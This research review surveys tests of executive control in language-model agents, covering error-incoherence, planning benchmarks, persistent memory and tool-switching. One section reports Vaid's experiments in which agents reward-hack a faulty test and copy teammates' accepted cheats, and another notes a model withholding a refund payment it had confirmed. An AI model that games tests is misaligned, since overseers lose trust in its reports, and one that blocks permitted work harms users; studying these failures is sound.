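Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between runs. Suppose an agent's code passes a test in 70 percent of runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 0.30. The average result of 0.7 is 0.3 short of the target, so the squared bias is 0.09. The remaining 0.21 is variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error due to variance, which here is 0.21 / 0.30, or 0.7. If the code never passes, the error is all bias and error-incoherence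 is 0.

The researchers used this coding measure and similar ones for science, general knowledge and AI safety questions. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

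Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the data were very noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent cannot do this with actions it can't undo, such as sending an email. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

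Critics objected to both the term and the conclusion. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argued that the researchers switched between their technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. By the technical definition, a model can have very high incoherence while making almost no errors. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The researchers later revised the paper to say "error-incoherence." Another of them, Sohl-Dickstein, defended the finding, arguing that errors that vary from run to run are less dangerous than a wrong goal pursued consistently.

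*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the comparison within questions. A long argument may make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. Longer attempts would then produce more varied errors because of the questions, whatever the model was like.

The main limitation for studying executive control is that the measure compares separate runs and does not track whether an agent keeps its goal within a run. An agent that always edited settings.py at step thirty would have perfectly consistent errors, despite abandoning its instruction every time. Another agent might keep its goal in every run but make a different arithmetic mistake each time, so its errors would be inconsistent. A model that can't solve a problem also gets the same bias score as one that deliberately fails it. The results therefore describe how failures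 vary, but they are weak evidence about whether agents keep their goals.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, where the record of earlier work includes other agents' decisions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents in teams pick up reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using GPT-5.6 Luna.

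Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests, but allowed the agent to stop and explain the problem. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labeled accepted or rejected. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several of the experiments.

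| What the agent had seen besides the task | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat in the record after review by another AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

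The contrast between 94 and 4 percent probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. The teams produced their own records, so problems that were easy to cheat on could have led to more cheating both earlier and later in the record. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid planted one accepted cheat in the record, and cheating rose from 44 to 96 percent. It rose from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

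Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. When the same conversation continued, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. The carry-over therefore depended mostly on whether the earlier conversation was still in the context window. In networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread between neighbors on the first problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

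The agents may have made a reasonable inference about what their users wanted. A new employee who sees the company accept work that breaks a written rule may likewise conclude that the rule no longer matters. Vaid's second condition supports this explanation, because the statement about acceptance raised cheating even when there was no cheat to copy. Agents were also much more likely to copy the same cheat when it was labeled as accepted, and they often gave the acceptance as their reason.

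But inference cannot explain all of the cheating. The audit note made clear that the decision had been a mistake and the cheater had been penalized for it, yet 68 percent of agents still cheated. About a third cheated even after a reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats. The record also gave agents working code for a test they could not pass honestly, so some may have known that the rule still applied and taken the easy solution anyway. That would be a failure of override. A failure of persistence is less likely, because the tasks were short and the rule came at the end of the instructions.

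Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a language model can keep to the rule against cheating under the same pressure. This would count as override only if Claude copied the cheat when nothing forbade it, which was not tested because every condition included the rule.

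## Tests of planning

In the running-total experiments, the models already had a plan to carry out, whereas planning tests require them to come up with one. This can involve three abilities: producing a valid plan, in which every action is allowed and the last one reaches the goal; searching for a plan by comparing possible sequences of actions and dropping those that fail; and revising a plan when something changes. Most benchmarks check only the finished plan, so they test the first ability directly and the other two hardly at all. A model could recall a valid plan without searching for one, and might be unable to revise it.

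### Blocksworld and its renamed versions

The most common test is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. It can hold one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. A four-block problem in *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) starts with A on B, B on C, and D alone on the table. The goal is to have D on C and A on B. The shortest plan takes eight actions:

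1. Lift A off B.
2. Put A on the table.
3. Lift B off C.
4. Put B on the table.
5. Pick up D.
6. Put D on C.
7. Pick up A.
8. Put A on B.

A starts on B, so half the goal is already met, and the plan has to undo that half to reach C. But you can solve any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. A model that has learned this method doesn't need to search or to resist a tempting move.

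Descriptions of Blocksworld are common in the text that models learn from. To check for memorized patterns, researchers rename its terms but keep the rules, so "pick up" might become "attack". *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey, describes the best-known renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld, as a test for training data leakage. A lower score after renaming doesn't prove memorization, because meaningful names also make rules easier to understand. People would probably do worse without them too.

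### From near zero to the level of specialized planners

The early results were poor. Even GPT-4 failed most of the Blocksworld tests in *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the problems had at most five blocks, and most could be solved in eight steps or fewer. People found the best plan only about 70 percent of the time in a preliminary test. Models did far worse when the problems used misleading names. A second 2023 paper with the same main title lists scores of 17 and 1 out of 600.

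The first reasoning models did better. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), a model from OpenAI's o1 family solved 247 of 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems, and 224 of 600 when the names were random strings. It took more than a minute per problem, while Fast Downward, a classical planner (a program that searches systematically through possible actions), solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (February 2025) tested twenty models and still recommended using "real" planners instead.

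That advice was out of date within a year. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt and no tools, and a program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor. The researchers later extended the study to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

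| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Language models can now produce valid plans, but very inefficiently. They need clusters of specialized chips for problems that a classical planner can often solve in seconds on one processor.

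Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that, even after renaming, it regularly recognized four of the eight kinds of problem, including Blocksworld, from their structure. It never recognized the other four. Renaming led it to solve a net seven fewer problems in each group, but the drop should have been smaller for the recognized kinds if recognition explained its success.

There is less evidence that the models search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the recipe of putting all the blocks on the table first, and Corrêa and colleagues note that models did especially well on problems with repetitive action patterns. Gemini solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, compared with 23 for the planner Scorpion Maidu. It did worse than the planner at Sokoban (15 against 22), a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle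 unsolvable. That result is consistent with a weakness in looking ahead. But Gemini also lost to the planner on elevator problems (36 against 45), which have a simple recipe but involve up to 470 passengers, so plan length alone probably causes some of the failures.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Length was also the main issue in a public argument in 2025 about whether reasoning models can reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles that can be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

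The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to write out every move. Their accuracy was high on small puzzles but collapsed starting at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also started to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. The Apple researchers concluded that the models lacked generalizable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

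One of three objections Lawsen (2025) made in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* was that the models ran into output length limits. But by Lawsen's own estimate of about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens), and the models failed well before that. Lawsen therefore argued that they were choosing to stop, and quoted one that had written "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." This may explain some failures, but a model that merely stops leaves a correct but unfinished list of moves, and Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks.

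Lawsen's second objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles could not be solved, was right. In these puzzles, actor-agent pairs cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet the study had counted them as failures by the models. The Apple researchers removed them and pointed out that models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

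The third objection was that the test measured the ability to write out long lists of moves. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data. Both points seem correct to me, but they concern different abilities. Writing the program shows that a model knows the procedure, while listing the moves shows whether it can follow that procedure for hundreds of steps.

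Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the limit on output, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. On River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles, and the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. The hardest puzzles were small, with four or five pairs and a boat for three. A boat for four allows the model to repeat the same routine, while a boat for three leaves very few safe sequences. These results suggest that the model was much better at repeating a routine than at searching for a solution.

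The Tower of Hanoi needs almost no search, because a simple rule gives each move. Failures are therefore more likely to be slips in carrying out the rule. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this. It gave the disks shuffled labels to rule out memorized solutions, and found that the collapse in accuracy fitted a gradual accumulation of small random errors. But a fixed error rate per move cannot fully explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10, so the size of the puzzle seems to affect even the early moves.

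*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), a rerun with newer models, found the same pattern at higher difficulty. It tested six models on nine puzzles. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80 percent of the tests, but most models still failed the hardest levels. The study repeats a weakness of the original, because it counts any incomplete or wrongly formatted answer as a "collapse". Its worked example of a water-jug puzzle also stops one pour short of the goal.

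An example in *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reveals more about control. A reasoning model was given a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 18 disks, in which the number of moves for each disk was fixed by the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). The puzzle is impossible because those numbers add up to 6,764, and moving 18 disks takes at least 262,143 moves. The model recalled the formula for the minimum but never compared the minimum with the total. In its reasoning, it repeated nearly the same sentence about what the problem might mean, which looks like perseveration.

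The original study supports only the fairly narrow finding that reasoning models from early 2025 made mistakes in long lists of moves well before they reached their token limits, even when given the algorithm. It does not establish the broader conclusion about reasoning, and the length at which models fail has since increased considerably. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a valid elevator plan of 1,729 steps, longer than the solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi.

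### Changing a plan

Revising a plan requires updating, which an early study tested with good controls. In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues adapted experiments that people had done with pictures or videos, so the questions were unlikely to be in the training text. In the simplest version, a lobby leads to room 1 or room 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which holds $10, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which holds $50, so room 2 is the best choice. Then the model learns either that room 5 now holds $100 or that the doors of rooms 3 and 4 have swapped destinations. Either change makes room 1 the best choice.

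The researchers used six different maps and replaced the rooms with people or objects in some versions. They collected 30 responses to each prompt from the OpenAI models at each of three levels of randomness. This let them separate the effect of the map from the effects of wording and chance. Models did worse on a branching map with 7 places than on one with 12 places in parallel lines, so size alone did not determine difficulty.

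GPT-4 scored 0.99 out of 1 when the destination was one step away and 0.55 when it was three steps away. On maps with dense clusters of rooms, it went in loops or used doors that did not exist, and more than 20 percent of its four-step plans contained an invented connection. Yet the models could list the real connections correctly when asked. After a change in the rewards or doors, GPT-4's average score ranged from 0.21 to 0.73, depending on the kind of change. It scored only 0.58 at finding the best reward before any change, so many of the later errors may come from poor planning in general rather than from failing to abandon an old plan. These models date from 2023, so the scores are dated, but the test design is still useful.

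*CostBench* (2025) applies the same idea to agents that use tools. Every tool has a price, chosen at random for each problem so that models can't memorize it, and the agent has to finish the task as cheaply as possible. Some tools do one step, and others combine several. The benchmark has a static mode and a dynamic mode, in which prices, available tools or the user's preferences can change during the task.

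Suppose three single-step tools cost 4, 5 and 6, and a combined tool does all three steps for 12. The combined tool is cheaper, since the single steps total 15. If its price rises to 20 before the agent uses it, the agent should switch to the single steps. If the agent has already paid 4 for the first step, it should ignore that money and compare only the costs of finishing from there.

A lower score in the dynamic mode could mean that the agent stuck to its old plan, or that it had trouble working out the new cheapest route. To tell these apart, researchers could give the same half-finished task and new prices to a fresh agent that never made the old plan. If the fresh agent finds the cheapest route and the original one doesn't, the old plan is interfering with the new one.

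### Giving each part of planning its own call

GPT-4 could recognize an invalid route when asked about it separately, but proposed such routes anyway. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, built a harness around this observation. Their Modular Agentic Planner divides planning among separate calls to the same model, each with its own instructions and a few examples:

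- One call sets a subgoal.
- A second proposes possible actions.
- A monitor checks each action against the rules and sends invalid ones back with an explanation.
- A predictor works out what state each action would lead to.
- An evaluator estimates how many steps would remain from that state.
- A coordinator decides whether the subgoal has been reached.

The planner looks about two moves ahead, takes the most promising action and repeats. On a disguised Tower of Hanoi with three disks, it solved nearly seven times as many problems as a single GPT-4 call. The table gives results on two harder tests from PlanBench, where the researchers left out the search to save money.

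| Method, all with GPT-4 | Delivery problems solved | Mystery Blocksworld solved |
|---|---|---|
| One call, no examples | 7% | 0.2% |
| One call with examples | 12% | 7.8% |
| One call with worked reasoning in the examples | 17% | 10.6% |
| Several calls that debate the answer | 16.2% | 7.3% |
| Modular planner | 24% | 27.4% |

The debate method also uses many calls, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. The monitor mattered most, since 31 percent of Tower of Hanoi moves were invalid without it, while removing other parts produced no invalid moves. The planner also transferred better to a different task. With examples only from the Tower of Hanoi, it solved 6.6 percent of Mystery Blocksworld problems, while single calls solved none.

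*A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, the version in Nature Communications, concludes that models can often perform the separate functions but struggle to coordinate them. This is close to Herd's view that a harness can supply missing executive function. The evidence is good for GPT-4, but it does not carry over easily to reasoning models, which can propose, check and reject actions within one long answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved far larger problems in a single call. Extra calls also don't always help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns at the Tower of Hanoi, with neither given the separate job of judging progress. The pair began to struggle at four disks, and often made legal moves back and forth without getting any closer to the goal.

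### When a correct plan is evidence of control

If one routine solves every problem of a given kind, practice alone can explain a model's correct plan. The standard Tower of Hanoi and ordinary Blocksworld both have such routines, which work for plans of any length. Success when the names in a problem are replaced with random ones is better evidence of planning, because the model has to work out which routine applies, but it mainly shows that the model can transfer a routine to new wording.

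Blocksworld would be a better test of override if the table in the four-block problem had room for only three stacks. Putting every block on the table would then be impossible, but the shortest plan would still have eight actions: move A onto D, B to the free space, A back onto B, and D onto C. The first move looks like a mistake because it covers D, which has to move later. If a model solved the ordinary version but failed this one, plan length could not explain the failure. Most likely, the model would have relied on the routine of putting every block on the table first.

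Even success on the harder version would not show how the model arrived at the plan. It might have compared several sequences in its written reasoning, or settled on one before writing anything, which only measurements of its activations could show. The most useful test of updating would be to change the problem halfway through. Blocking the free space after the first move would distinguish a model that checks its plan from one that follows a fixed list, because the next move in the old plan, putting B there, would no longer be possible. Opening a fourth space would not distinguish them if the old plan were still the shortest, because both models would carry on as before.

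## Tests of stored memory and tool choice

Agents often work for longer than one context window can cover, and many resume a job days later. Suppose the programmer tells the billing agent on Monday to leave settings.py alone, then starts a new session on Tuesday. The model can't access Monday's conversation unless the harness saved it and puts it back into the context window. If the agent leaves the file alone on Tuesday, that is partly due to the harness, and it isn't obvious how much. The same problem comes up when an agent chooses between tools, because its choice depends partly on descriptions that developers wrote.

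### How persistent memory works

Persistent memory is information that a harness stores outside the context window for use in later sessions. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, built several versions modeled on existing systems. They all follow roughly the same steps:

1. After a session, the software saves something from it. This can be the raw conversation cut into pieces, a list of facts that a model extracts, or a summary that a model writes.
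2. If the system stores facts, a model compares each new fact with similar old ones. It then adds the new fact, uses it to replace an old one, or ignores it as a repeat.
3. When a new message arrives, the software searches the stored entries. It looks for shared keywords or compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for texts with similar meanings.
4. The software copies the best matches (five in this study) into the context window beside the new message.
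5. The model answers from that text, without seeing the rest of the store.

A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), puts the cycle into two equations:

a = π(x, R(M, x), g)

M′ = U(M, x, a, o, r)

The model π chooses an action a from the new input x, the active goals g, and whatever the reading step R retrieves from the memory M. The writing step U then produces a new memory M′ from the old one, the input, the action, its result o and any reward r. One bad entry can therefore affect actions long after the system writes it. If the writing step saved Monday's instruction as "do not edit settings files," the agent might refuse to edit those files in every later project.

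Reading from memory and writing to it can each be done by ordinary code or by a separate call to a model with its own instructions. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, most systems use a fixed procedure to decide what to write. Developers have therefore usually controlled what gets written, which is the decision that would reveal most about a model's control of its own memory.

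### What the memory benchmarks measure

*LongMemEval* (2024) tests chat assistants on five abilities: finding a fact, combining information from several sessions, reasoning about time, handling updated information, and abstaining when the history doesn't contain the answer. According to *Selective Forgetting* (2026), it has 500 questions, each with its own conversation history. In an update question, a detail changes between sessions and the assistant must give the latest version.

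*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) presents MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a long text in pieces and then answers questions about it. It tests retrieval, learning from examples, understanding a long text as a whole, and selective forgetting. In the forgetting test, the agent receives numbered facts that contradict earlier ones, with a prompt explaining that facts with larger numbers are newer. Some questions require one fact, while others, such as where a person's spouse died, require several.

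At the full length of about 262,000 tokens, the best system, GPT-5 mini with all the text in its context window, answered 78 percent of the one-fact questions and 28 percent of those that needed several facts. On the questions that needed several facts, the reasoning model o4-mini scored 80 percent with 6,000 tokens of text but 14 percent with 32,000. It could therefore apply the rule about newer facts, but not reliably in a long text.

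A low score in this test can also have a cause unrelated to memory. The newer facts are deliberately false, and *CMI-Mem* (2026) warns that the answering model may detect the conflict and rely on its own knowledge instead of the retrieved memory.

*What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) reports higher scores with newer models. With the paper's memory system, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 94 percent of LongMemEval's 78 update questions and 74 percent of 100 MemoryAgentBench questions that needed several facts. Both sets were easier than the full benchmarks because the first included only the relevant sessions and the second used the 6,000-token text.

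Their system never deletes an old fact, but hides it when a question is about the present. If someone has changed jobs, the system retrieves only the new employer for a question about her current job, but can retrieve both for a question about her career. When the researchers turned off the hiding, Luna's scores fell to 60 and 51 percent. The system had misleadingly labeled the old facts as active, so the drop is not clear evidence of a failure to favor newer information.

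Hiding the replaced facts also relies on Luna, which identifies them in a separate call with its own instructions. As with the modular planner built on GPT-4, the model can do the job when instructed to, and the harness provides that instruction.

Two other benchmarks from 2026 test tasks closer to the work agents do. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) has 451 questions about the records of agents that had used shopping sites, a forum and office software. The questions cover page layouts, the effects of actions, procedures and recurring pitfalls, and some contain a false assumption that the system has to notice. The records contain up to 115 million tokens. The best memory system, a coding agent that searches the records as files, scored 72.5 percent, and the best standard retrieval system scored 48.5 percent.

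He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MemoryArena* that answering questions about the past is different from using it. In one of their tasks, the agent must choose a TV stand that fits the television it bought in an earlier session. In another, a traveler asks to join Rebecca for dinner on the second day, so the agent has to know Rebecca's plans. Agents that score close to the maximum on LoCoMo, an older recall test, completed few of these tasks. *Harness the Memory* (2026) tested one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the travel tasks with several kinds of memory. The model scored between 2.6 and 4.0 percent with each kind, even with partial credit. The tasks may be too hard for a model of that size, regardless of the kind of memory it has.

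### Good recall without deciding what to store

A system can recall well even if no model decides what to keep. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-5 mini throughout and varied only what the software stored and how it searched. The table shows the percentage of 1,540 LoCoMo questions answered correctly.

| What the software stored | Search by meaning | Search by keyword | Both, with a model ranking the results |
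|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pieces of conversation | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Facts extracted by a model | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| A summary of each session | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

The best result came from storing everything in pieces of three turns each, so a system can do well on this test without judging what is worth storing. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) makes the related criticism that most benchmarks test retrieval from past sessions and neglect how a system builds up and revises its memories.

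*MEMAUDIT* (2026) scores the writing step separately. It limits the storage space and compares the value of what a system saved with that of the best possible selection. If the best selection is worth 10 points and the system's is worth 7, the system scores 0.7. This score is evidence about the model's control only if the model made the selection without detailed instructions. The private notepads in the guessing games came closer to testing the model's control, because one model played far worse when it had to decide for itself when to write.

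In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested whether stored facts change what an agent does. In one customer-support task, a user and the agent agree on a partial refund, change the amount in a later session, and then arrange payment in a third session without repeating the amount. The agent has to enter the latest amount. The researchers tried several memory systems with each of three models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

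When the memory was a summary that a model rewrote after each session, the agents succeeded in 80 to 100 percent of tasks with changed facts, depending on the model and the kind of work. When the software searched old conversations by meaning, they succeeded in 30 to 95 percent. In an earlier run with GPT-4.1 mini, this kind of search retrieved the correct value 55 times, but the agent acted on it only 30 times.

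That 55 percent is weak evidence of poor updating. The search returned old and new values together without marking which was newer, so the model often could not tell. When the software supplied the full history in order, all three models succeeded every time in the main experiment. The automatic check also missed some cases in which the agent had used the right value in a different format.

Success in this study depended heavily on how the software recorded facts. In IT tasks that required combining several facts, success fell from 100 to 40 percent when a general-purpose model replaced hand-written rules for extracting the facts. Yuan and colleagues had found a smaller gap of 8 to 13 points between the best and worst storage methods. Their questions had no separate category for facts that change, which probably explains part of the difference.

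Claude Opus 4.8 failed some refund tasks for a different reason. Even with the full history, it succeeded only 75 percent of the time because it sometimes quoted the right amount and then declined to pay. It wrote that the evidence for the new amount "traces back only to my own confirmation messages," which repeated what the user had claimed, and it asked for a supervisor's approval. The benchmark counts this as failure, although a careful employee might do the same. The other models paid under the same harness, so the caution came from the model. This was a small test in one domain, but it shows a model holding back an action prompted by its memory.

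### Whether control becomes necessary only with memory

Park (2026) argues in *Position*, a paper on memory in AI, that regulation and task switching have had little reason to appear in language models so far. Park compares training to the way people form habits, gradually and through repetition. Models lack episodic memory, which stores a particular event after a single experience. A model can plan within its context window when the task fits there, but a year-long project would require memory beyond the window. The agent would then have to choose among many stored goals and filter out those that don't matter that day.

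The second part of this argument is plausible. The refund task is a small example of the problem, because storing every amount also creates competition between the amounts. But Park's claim that models without episodic memory do not need inhibition or task switching is too strong. The Stroop lists and the trading simulation required one or the other within a single context window, and models often failed. A model needs control whenever two cues in its text call for different actions, and stored memory adds more such cues.

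### A card-sorting test with tools

Ye's set-shifting test also keeps the whole history in the context window. It adapts card sorting to office work, with tools in place of sorting rules. At each turn, a user asks the agent to arrange a meeting, such as a 75-minute one between Hiroshi and Lena on Tuesday morning. The agent has three groups of five tools for finding a free time. All fifteen tools take the same inputs and do the same job, differing only in name and description. Only one group works at a time, and tools in the other two return only a failure message.

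Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25, with no announcement of the change. After turn 40, the software makes three copies of the session. Group A works again in one copy, group C works for the first time in another, and group B keeps working in the third, which serves as a control. After turn 65, the two copies in which the working group changed split again in the same way and run until turn 90.

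The copies have the same history up to the split, so comparing them isolates the effect of the change. Ye needed this control because an agent that rarely calls group C after turn 40 might never have settled on group B, which would mean it had trouble forming a routine rather than leaving one.

For each stretch after a change, the share s is the fraction of the agent's calls to these three groups that went to the working one. Set-shifting accuracy is the product of the shares:

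Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

Suppose an agent makes 25 calls after the first change and 20 go to group B, so s₁ is 0.8. After the second change it makes 30 calls and 15 go to group C, so s₂ is 0.5. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If half its calls after a third change are also correct, accuracy falls to 0.2. The score therefore tends to drop as a run includes more changes, so only runs with the same number of changes are comparable.

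The score also penalizes extra calls. An agent that called one working tool and one broken tool at every turn would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after two changes, although it always found a tool that worked. GPT-5.5 had a similar average accuracy, 0.27, when the group of working tools changed from A to B and back to A, and it completed every task.

### Locking onto a routine, or calling everything

The table compares the control with the copy in which group C started working after turn 40. Ye ran each model 16 times. A task counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working tool, uses the other tools the task requires, and avoids forbidden actions such as sending the email.

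| Model | Calls to the working group: no change | Calls to the working group: change to C | Tasks completed: no change | Tasks completed: change to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 40% | 17% | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 40% | 94% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 23% | 80% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 25% | 98% | 87% |

Every model did worse after the change, but in different ways. The first three often called the same combination of groups at every turn, doing so in 50 to 66 percent of the stretches, compared with only 9 percent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 usually kept calling the working group but also called one or both of the others.

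One DeepSeek run started with group A and was still using only those tools after turn 40, although they had not worked for 25 turns. At turn 41 it tried two of them, noted "All failed," and drafted the email anyway, using a meeting time from another tool that compares time zones and lists free times. The agent could already write a plausible email, so it had little reason to keep searching, and its behavior may not be the severe perseveration it resembles.

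To find out which failures were perseveration in the strict sense, Ye checked which runs had settled on group B before it stopped working. In 12 of DeepSeek's 16 runs and 10 of Gemini's, at least 80 percent of the calls just before the change went to B. When those runs later missed the working group, they went back to B 100 percent of the time for DeepSeek and 93 percent for Gemini, as a perseverating card sorter would. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so most of its failures were failures to form a routine around the working tools.

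GPT-5.5 had also settled on B in only two runs, but its extra calls are harder to judge. They waste time and money, yet they protect the agent when a tool breaks without warning, as happened in this test. The usual prompt did not require the agent to use a single group, so GPT-5.5's low accuracy is mostly evidence of hedging. Its completion rate still fell from 98 to 87 percent when the new group took over, so the hedging did not fully protect it.

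The bare failure message might have given the agents too little information. In a small follow-up, Ye replaced it with a notice that the tool was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5 made fewer extra calls, but accuracy hardly changed for either GPT-5.5 (0.06 before and 0.05 after) or DeepSeek.

### What a policy prompt adds

Ye then added a policy to the system prompt under which the agent was to reuse the tool that had succeeded most recently, "switch immediately to a different tool group the moment it fails," and avoid mixing groups in one turn. The last two columns of the table give the share of turns in which the agent called no working tool after a change to the new group.

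| Model | Accuracy, usual prompt | Accuracy, with policy | Missed the working group, usual prompt | Missed it, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek may already have been able to switch and only needed a cue. The policy doesn't specify which group works or when that will change, so the agent still has to notice a failure, try the alternatives and remember what succeeded. In one run with the policy, DeepSeek found at turn 41 that group B had failed, tried A, then C, and called only C on the next nine turns. The two weaker models barely improved with the same instructions, so the instructions alone cannot produce the behavior.

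The other interpretation is that the prompt supplied the control. The prompt contains the whole strategy, which a few lines of ordinary code could carry out. People taking the card-sorting test have to work out that strategy for themselves. An agent that switches only when following a standing instruction behaves as the prompt-following explanation predicts.

GPT-5.5's rise in accuracy from 0.14 to 0.86 is weaker evidence of updating than DeepSeek's smaller gain. GPT-5.5 had already been calling the working group on most turns, but calling the others too lowered its score. An instruction not to mix groups would raise that score sharply even if the model became no better at noticing failures. DeepSeek had often failed to call the working group at all, and it stopped making that mistake.

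The result fits an intermediate position, that these two models can carry out a switching strategy but do not reliably adopt one without being told to. Researchers could test this with a prompt that gives a goal, such as finishing each task with as few failed calls as possible, but not the method. If GPT-5.5 then settled on one group and left it after a failure, it would have worked out the strategy itself.

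### How wording affects tool choice

An agent's choice of tool can also depend on how the tool is described. Ye cites *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable* (Faghih et al., 2025), which showed that editing the descriptions of two tools with identical arguments shifted which one models selected. Ye also cites *BiasBusters* (2026), which reports that models fixate on particular tools. A stable preference for one tool is therefore poor evidence that the agent has learned which tool works.

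Ye guarded against this by using neutral descriptions and changing the order of the tools between runs. In a further check with GPT-5.5, which used only four runs, the three groups swapped roles. Whichever group started to work last still received the smallest share of calls, so the tools' history mattered and their names could not explain the result.

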